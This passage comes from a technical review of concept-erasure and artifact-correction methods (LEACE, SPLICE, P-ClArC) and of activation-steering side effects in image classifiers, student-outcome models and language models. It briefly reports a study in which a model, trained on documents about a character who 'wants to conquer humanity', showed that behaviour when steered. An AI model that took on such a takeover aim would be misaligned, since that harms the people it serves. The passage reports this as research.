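Protecting d also makes the result less sensitive to the choice of reference point z. If z lies anywhere on the line through the two clean class means, the oblique projection leaves both means unchanged. In the running example, with z at the benign mean, the perpendicular projection misclassifies almost every clean malignant image. The oblique projection classifies 95% of them correctly with the same threshold.

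### A kept class response is not recovered evidence

The oblique projection in the running example is the slanted one from the discussion of refitting. It gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.80, the same as the perpendicular projection. In a layer with two activations, every head whose output doesn't depend on the band-aid is a multiple of (1, −0.75), whatever the choice of u.

Larger layers leave more freedom in choosing the projection, and a frozen head can have a different signal-to-noise ratio after each one. But both projections delete the same direction, so by the equivalence theorem an unpenalised head refitted after either one makes the same predictions. SPLICE repairs only the mismatch between a frozen head and the activations it receives after projection.

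The oblique projection reduces accuracy more as the artifact and class directions approach each other. Let c be their overlap in a two-activation layer with equal noise in both directions. The projection preserves the class response but multiplies the score's noise by 1/√(1 − c²), compared with using the class direction alone. For c = 0.99, the factor is 7.1. With class means four noise units apart, clean accuracy would be 61%, even though the average scores of the two classes would be as far apart as before. Many scores would fall far on the wrong side of the threshold, so the classifier would make high-confidence errors.

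If the artifact and class directions coincide, no solution exists, because the projection would have to remove a vector and also leave it unchanged. UᵀV then has no inverse, and the theorem behind SPLICE rules this case out by assuming that the whitened artifact and class directions have no direction in common. With many classes, protecting every pairwise difference brings the protected subspace closer to the artifact vector than any single difference is.

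### Biographies and language models

On the biographies with 28 professions, SPLICE hardly improved on LEACE. Both reached 81.1% accuracy with the last layer frozen. With every profession weighted equally, accuracy was 65.5% before any deletion, 62.2% after the perpendicular projection, 65.1% after LEACE and 65.2% after SPLICE. Most of the benefit therefore came from using an oblique projection, whether LEACE or SPLICE.

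The methods differ more when the class and the concept are strongly correlated. In the version of the task where the only classes are professor and non-professor, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters made profession and gender agree in 90% of the training biographies. They then measured how much of the squared length of the class covariance each projection kept. SPLICE kept all of it by construction, LEACE kept 7% and the perpendicular projection kept 0.1%. The 0.1% figure means the class and gender covariances had an overlap above 0.999. After a refit with regularization, SPLICE still gave higher accuracy than the others on test biographies without the correlation.

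Oblique projection suits language models because retraining their output layer is seldom practical. In one experiment, the aim was to remove gender stereotypes about professions from Llama models while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The models completed sentences such as "the plumber wanted that", and each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", with the stereotype score first. A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

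| Model | Uncorrected | Perpendicular | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.7 | 0.80 / 5.9 | 0.85 / 12.1 | 0.79 / 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.2 | 0.84 / 4.8 | 0.88 / 16.3 | 0.81 / 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 19.0 | 0.87 / 3.5 | 0.88 / 7.7 | 0.82 / 13.4 |

All three projections nearly removed the influence of stereotypes, but the perpendicular one damaged factual information by far the most. SPLICE also changed the original behaviour, making the factual score much more influential in both Llama 2 models. Applying it to the last nine layers of the 7B model raised the factor to 78. In a separate test with 40 professions to protect, applying SPLICE to more layers lowered accuracy.

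There is little evidence on images. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters applied SPLICE to the raw pixels of CelebA faces to remove information about smiling while preserving information about glasses. It darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without, which again looks more like amplification than preservation. It is unclear how well SPLICE would work in place of P-ClArC inside an image classifier.

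### Could protecting the class protect the artifact?

The class direction is also an estimate. If half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones have a band-aid, the difference between the class means is d + 0.5p. A developer who protects this vector therefore protects part of the band-aid direction p along with the lesion direction d.

The objection is sound when applied to rotation. In the running example, d + 0.5p is (1.3, 0.4). Projecting out the vector perpendicular to it leaves 1.01 of the band-aid's effect of 1.4, compared with 0.6 when the developer knows d exactly. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a band-aid is then 9%, compared with 34% when d is known exactly.

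An oblique projection is less vulnerable because P v = 0 holds whichever other directions it protects. If v is accurate, a band-aid cannot change the score. The mistake in d instead changes how the projection treats clean images. Since P p = 0 and P(d + 0.5p) = d + 0.5p, we get P d = d + 0.5p, so the class response rises from 1 to 1.7. The signal-to-noise ratio stays at 0.80, and the developer only has to check the threshold. A similar effect may explain part of the amplification in the Llama 2 models, if professions with high factual scores also tended to have high stereotype scores in the training prompts.

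An error in v is more dangerous. Suppose the developer estimates it from the same unbalanced images and gets a multiple of p + sd, where s is the difference in the share of benign lesions between images with and without a band-aid. Any linear head must then give this vector a score of zero, which means

artifact effect = −s × class response

The band-aid now counts as evidence for the opposite class. With the shares above, s is 2/3. This applies to LEACE, SPLICE and the perpendicular projection, and refitting the head doesn't help.

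Holstege, Wouters and colleagues observed this reversal when they applied LEACE to the bird photographs with 90% agreement, where s is 0.8. Before LEACE, accuracy averaged over the two types of bird was 95% on their usual backgrounds and 75% on unusual ones. Afterwards, it was 70% on usual backgrounds and 93% on unusual ones.

The remedy is again to use better samples, estimating the class direction d from images without the artifact and the artifact direction v from pairs or within-class comparisons. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) fits a separate LEACE projection for each class label, based on mean differences within that class. A diagnostic classifier can't select a projection by class because the class is what it has to predict, so it needs a single v averaged over the classes.

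A d estimated from clean images can still include an artifact, because "clean" only means free of the artifacts that someone has labelled. For example, if doctors draw on the skin around malignant lesions more often than around benign ones, a d estimated from images without band-aids still includes some of the skin-marker direction. SPLICE would then preserve the head's response to that mixture. A developer who thinks to check for skin markers could detect the problem by inserting them into test images of both classes.

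## Tests of whether overlap predicts damage

P-ClArC deletes the part of the class direction d that lies along the artifact vector v, and overlap measures that part exactly. To treat a large overlap as a forecast of lost accuracy, a developer also has to accept four premises:

1. v captures what the artifact does to the activations.
2. d captures the evidence about the class that the network uses.
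3. The layers after the projection respond roughly linearly.
4. The reference point z is neutral, so projection doesn't push clean images towards one class.

### Overlap and clean accuracy in the same networks

Bareeva and colleagues come closest to testing on images whether overlap predicts damage. They first checked the perpendicularity assumption, which implies that clean images don't vary along the artifact direction v, by comparing 500 random clean images with the images that contained the artifact. In ResNet18, clean images varied considerably along both the green-box vector in FunnyBirds and the reflection vector in ISIC2019. The vectors for band-aids, skin markers and reflections were also not perpendicular to the mean directions of the clean diagnostic classes.

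They then took patterns estimated from paired images and projected them out after the last convolutional layer, leaving the head unchanged. One FunnyBirds set had two species and the green box. The other had ten species and ten background objects, and in training those objects appeared only with the first species. In ISIC2019, they removed all three artifacts together.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | F1 after | F1 if every image got the same label |
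|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | ResNet18 | 98.8% | 40.1% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Green box | VGG16 | 98.8% | 59.9% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Green box | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% | 91.6% | 90.9% | 47.8% |
| Ten objects | ResNet18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Ten objects | VGG16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Ten objects | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| ISIC2019 | ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 21.5% | 9.5% |
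| ISIC2019 | VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 30.9% | 9.7% |
| ISIC2019 | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Clean accuracy fell in all nine cases, by 8 to 90 percentage points. It returned to within about three points of its original value in every case when the correction was applied only to images that a detector had flagged and that the network had assigned to a class linked to the artifact.

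The last two columns suggest that some classifiers failed by giving every clean image the same label. The F1 score of a class is high only if the classifier finds most of that class's images and rarely gives its label to other images, and the table gives the average over classes. If a classifier gives every image the same label, and a share p of the images belong to that class, that class's F1 score is 2p/(1 + p) and every other class scores zero. With two classes and p = 0.401, the average is 28.6%, which is what ResNet18 scored. The two columns agree to the last digit in five of the nine cases, so those classifiers almost certainly failed this way.

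Once a model assigns every test image to one class, its accuracy is the share of images that belong to that class. The green-box figures fit a test set with 67 clean pictures of the first species and 100 of the second. ResNet18 assigned all of them to the first species, for an accuracy of 40.1%, and VGG16 assigned all of them to the second, for 59.9%. ResNet18's loss looks about 20 points worse only because the test set contains fewer clean pictures of the first species. The size of such a loss is therefore a poor measure of how much class evidence the projection deleted.

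These experiments found both overlap and severe damage, but they do not show that damage grows with overlap. In the ten-object and ISIC2019 experiments, the projection deleted several vectors at once, so the main results give one accuracy for a set of cosines. Bareeva and colleagues also plotted VGG16's clean accuracy against the number of objects removed, and accuracy fell as more were removed. However, each added vector may have had a large or a small overlap with the classes.

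Their table of cosines for the ten objects in EfficientNet-B0 allows a rough estimate of how much of each class direction projection removes. The joint subspace contains every artifact vector, so the fraction of a class direction's squared length that projection removes is at least its largest squared cosine with any one of those vectors. This lower bound ranges from 18% for one species to 81% for another. Losses that large make the collapse in accuracy unsurprising.

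The ten objects are not independent cases, though. Four have large positive cosines with the third species and negative cosines with the fifth, sixth and seventh, and another four show the opposite pattern. Much of what they have in common may be a single direction.

EfficientNet-B0's accuracy also fell on ISIC photographs that do contain an artifact, from 83.9% to 60.7%. That drop alone would not be evidence of damage, because a successful correction would also lower accuracy on these photographs, where the artifacts still appear with their usual classes.

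### How much of the artifact v captures

If a direction v has a cosine similarity of c with the shift that an artifact causes, projecting out v leaves √(1 − c²) of the shift's length. For the green box in EfficientNet-B0, c averaged 0.859, one of the best matches that Bareeva and colleagues found. At that value, about half the length of a typical shift would remain. The correction failed, and accuracy on pictures with the box fell from 6.1% before projection to 3.0% afterwards. This case also had the smallest loss of clean accuracy, so a small loss can accompany a failed correction.

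For band-aids in ResNet18, v matched the shift so poorly that projection would leave about 91% of the shift's length. For reflections, a better match seems to help, as expected. VGG16 had the best match, with a cosine of 0.919, and projection raised its accuracy on poisoned images from 20.1% to 56.8%. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, the cosines were 0.617 and 0.655, and accuracy on poisoned images fell by about five and six points. VGG16 also had the most room to improve, and three networks are too few to tell whether that or the better match explains its gain.

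With a poor v, the developer may therefore lose clean accuracy without removing the shortcut.

### Class means as a stand-in for the evidence used

All ten background objects occurred only with the first species in training, so in a network that uses them, they presumably raise that species' score. Yet five of their ten vectors have a negative cosine with the first species' mean direction. An artifact's cosine with a class mean can therefore fail to show even whether the artifact raises or lowers that class's score.

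Predictions that use the head's actual weights are much more accurate, as in the class-forgetting experiments of Cai and colleagues. The weak point is therefore using d in place of w.

### The reference point and the layers after the projection

In both FunnyBirds sets, the clean pictures used to obtain z appear to have come only from the first species, so projection could push the other species towards it. After projection, ResNet18 did assign every clean picture in both sets to the first species.

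ISIC2019 fits the same explanation. The negative examples for each artifact came from the diagnostic classes in which it usually occurs, and band-aids and skin markers both occur on ordinary moles. After projection, EfficientNet-B0 assigned every clean image to a single class that makes up 51.5% of them, presumably ordinary moles, the largest class in the collection.

If z caused these collapses, adjusting the threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy, as it did in the earlier worked example. Bareeva and colleagues kept the original thresholds, so their figures combine the accuracy lost to misplaced thresholds with the accuracy lost to deleted evidence.

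A shift in z does not explain every case. VGG16 assigned even the clean first-species pictures to the second species. In the ten-object set, EfficientNet-B0 assigned every picture to a single species other than the first. If the head were linear and z were as described above, the average first-species picture would have kept its scores, so at least one of these assumptions must be false. VGG16 has several non-linear layers after its last convolution, which could explain its result. The same explanation could also apply to EfficientNet-B0 if the projection came before a non-linear step, or its z may have differed from the average test picture.

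### Announced and measured costs on student records

Student records provide a better numerical test than these images, although the attribute removed is a student's group, not an artifact. Hounzinhin and colleagues used three datasets to test their formula for the minimum damage, Var(ŷ)ρ², where ρ is the overlap after whitening. ASSISTments and Eedi contain school pupils' answers to exercises, and OULAD contains records of distance-learning students at the Open University.

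Gender and disability can be compared directly in OULAD because the students and the predicted outcome are the same. The best linear model predicted similar gaps, 0.024 for gender and 0.029 for disability. But ρ was 0.27 for gender and 0.77 for disability, so the formula gives a cost about eight times as high for disability ((0.77/0.27)² ≈ 8.1). On held-out students in Eedi and OULAD, the cost of linear removal stayed within 1% to 8% of the formula. Because the match on the training data is exact by construction, the held-out result shows that the estimate holds for new students but is not an independent test of the theory.

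Deleting any direction makes a model smaller, so Hounzinhin and colleagues compared deleting the group directions with deleting the same number of other directions. They deleted four directions from a model that forecasts a student's next state. In 21 of 25 data splits, deleting the group directions caused more error than any of the 50 random choices. Deleting the four directions with the least variance added almost no error. On ASSISTments, deleting four group directions raised the error from 0.007 to 0.058, and LEACE raised it to 0.055 by deleting only one.

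Deleting the four directions with the most variance did almost as much damage as deleting the group directions, even though it didn't use the group labels. Deleting the group directions reduced accuracy because they also carried information about what the students knew. On ASSISTments, the estimated group score had a correlation of 0.86 with knowledge. This supports the idea behind overlap, that the damage from deleting a direction depends on what other information it carries.

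The formula was much less accurate for predictors that were not optimal. Hounzinhin and colleagues also forecast several steps ahead by applying a one-step model repeatedly. Removing the group score from those forecasts did between 0.6 and 3.1 times the damage the formula predicted on ASSISTments and Eedi, and between 0.15 and 1.8 times on OULAD. A frozen image classifier that has learned a shortcut is more like these forecasts than like the optimal predictor, so the formula could be wrong by a similar factor for P-ClArC.

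They also tested whether a developer could state in advance how much a correction would increase error. A recurrent network predicted whether a pupil would answer the next question correctly, and the correction subtracted a multiple of an estimated group score from its output. They measured error with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. On Eedi, the increase stated in advance was between 0.018 and 0.023 across five splits, and the increase measured on new classes was between 0.017 and 0.027.

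All five measured accuracy losses fell inside the intervals predicted in advance. But those intervals were one to two times as wide as the losses, and the splits shared pupils. The correction also failed to transfer in one split, where it reversed only about a fifth of the gap. The predictions therefore gave the right order of magnitude but were not precise.

On ASSISTments, the procedure abstained in all five splits. It gives no estimate of the damage if it finds no detectable gap, if the group score carries no detectable information, or if the estimate varies too much when the group model is refitted. Abstaining was sensible, because applying the correction anyway raised the Brier score by 0.26 in one split, more than ten times the average increase on Eedi. A developer who has few examples of an image artifact could face the same problem, and a single cosine would not show that the estimate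 was unstable.

### Side effects in language models

The clearest evidence against using cosines as forecasts comes from language models. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more concise. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

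Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for prompts that express a behaviour and prompts that suppress it, which makes it a pattern-based CAV. Ong and colleagues added the vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts. A separate language model rated every response for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. In each model, between 47 and 52 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, and Ong and colleagues counted side effects only from these.

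Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points.

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict each side effect from the cosine between the two behaviours' vectors. The table gives the share of variance that the cosine explained for behaviours left out of the fit. The best variant is the most successful of several modified cosines, including whitened ones.

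| Model | Ordinary cosine | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 19.4% |

Whitening helped in both Gemma models but not in Qwen2.5-7B. Ong and colleagues could identify the best variant of the cosine only after measuring the side effects, so a developer who has not yet steered the model would not know which variant to rely on.

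The sign of the effect often depended on which behaviour was steered. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction also did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal, so a low cosine is poor evidence that a steering vector will leave refusals unchanged.

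Cosines were better at predicting a vector's total side effects than at predicting which behaviours it would damage. Summed over all the other behaviours, they had rank correlations with total side effects of 0.51, 0.84 and 0.34 in the three models. Differences in steering strength between vectors could account for part of this relationship. Total overlap may still help a developer decide which corrections to test most carefully, even if it can't identify what each one will damage.

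A second experiment removed the overlap directly. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character loves owls and acacia trees, another is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and a third explains science like a rubber duck and discourages friendships. Steering the model towards the first behaviour of each pair also brought out the second, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of responses respectively. The same steering did not bring out the second behaviour in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

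Hahm and colleagues then projected the second behaviour's direction out of the first behaviour's steering vector, removing their overlap at that layer. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of responses. These are the highest rates across many layers and strengths, and the settings that produced them changed after the projection, so the average effect could have fallen. The figures also probably come from only ten answers per setting, too few for a ten-point change to be informative. Even so, linear overlap between the two estimated vectors can't fully explain why the second behaviour appears.

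### Why steering and projection give different answers

For a linear head with weights w, steering by adding cv changes every image's score by the same amount, c(w·v), whereas projecting out v changes each score by an amount that depends on the image. If v·d is zero, projection leaves the gap between the two class means unchanged. That condition doesn't guarantee that steering is harmless, because the effect of steering depends only on how the later layers respond to v. Ong and colleagues' results show that a cosine between two mean differences predicts this response badly, but they don't contradict the calculation of how much of d a projection deletes.

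The cosine is also symmetric, but adding A's vector can affect behaviour B differently from how adding B's vector affects behaviour A. Suppose the vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6, and the network measures A with weights (1, −1) and B with weights (1, 0). Adding A's vector raises B by 1, but adding B's vector changes A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The effects can therefore have opposite signs even in a linear network, because the direction that changes a behaviour differs from the weights that measure it.

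The same example shows that a side effect can remain after the overlap is removed. Projecting B's vector out of A's and scaling the result to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). This vector is perpendicular to B's but still raises B by 0.8. The weights that detect B are not parallel to B's vector, so removing that vector doesn't remove B's response.

Later layers can rotate and stretch a change before the network uses it. Ong and colleagues modelled this by fitting a linear map from the steered layer to a layer four or five steps later, and a linear detector for each behaviour at that later layer, both on ordinary text without steering. Predictions from the map had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the ordinary cosine. Repeated measurements would correlate with each other at about 0.8 to 0.9, so most of the predictable variation remained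 unexplained.

Adding a curved term to the relation between steering strength and rating typically raised R² by only 0.06 to 0.08, so strong non-linearity was not the main problem, at least for changes in strength. This suggests that a roughly linear response is not enough for a cosine to predict the effect. The developer also needs weights that account for what the later layers do.

For artifact correction, the corresponding step is to measure the head's response to v directly. The target's sensitivity also matters. In Ong and colleagues' data, which behaviour was affected explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while which behaviour was steered explained only 5% to 15%. Classes may also differ in how sensitive they are to projection. Two species that differ only in their beaks have fewer distinguishing features than a horse and a bird, so the same overlap could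 reduce accuracy more for the two species.

### The missing comparison across artifacts

No published study appears to have measured the loss of clean accuracy for many artifacts, one at a time, and regressed it on their overlap with class directions. The CelebA timestamp experiment of Erogullari and colleagues changed the overlap of only one artifact. Several studies of other methods come closer to such a test.

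In image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that removing a concept did more damage to neighbouring concepts whose activations overlapped more with its own. Stronger removal did not explain this pattern, because the methods were least successful at removing dogs, the concept with the most overlap. However, in an extension to five more concepts, the correlations were too uncertain to be individually significant. Overlap also varied between networks, so a developer would have to measure it for each one. For castles, it was 0.27 in one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.72 in another.

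To test their method, joint subspace estimation, Holstege and colleagues trained the text model BERT on data in which the unwanted feature never varied, so the feature could not help the model predict the class. They then estimated removal directions from other data, varying how strongly the feature correlated with the class. With the other methods they tested, a higher correlation led to a greater loss of class features and worse performance on the class task. This supports a link between overlap and damage, but the overlap came largely from the choice of samples.

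The small networks of Samanta and colleagues are the extreme case, with two features in exactly opposite directions. After deletion, the error on the second feature was 0.046, no better than the error of about 0.041 from always answering "absent" on their data. The prediction of complete loss was correct here, but practical decisions concern partial overlaps.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) compares only the geometry of several concepts, using their leading 20 directions in five language models. It calculates that deleting the directions for political leaning would preserve between 81.8% and 96.5% of the squared length of the directions for sentiment or depression. This doesn't establish how much worse a model would become at recognising sentiment or depression.

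A proper test for P-ClArC would project out one artifact at a time from the same network, with the head frozen and the threshold readjusted, and record clean accuracy for every class. It would include artifacts with small, medium and large overlaps, and random directions as a control. It should compare the cosine with the predicted share of the class response lost, (w·v)(v·d)/(w·d), since the two can differ when the head has learned a shortcut. Repeating the test with a refitted head would show how much of the loss is permanent.

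A test also needs enough artifacts to detect a correlation between overlap and damage. With ten independent artifacts, the correlation must exceed about 0.63 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. With 30, the threshold is about 0.36. If cosines predicted damage only as well as Ong and colleagues' best variant predicted side effects, the correlation would be about 0.48, and a study of ten artifacts would probably fail to detect it.
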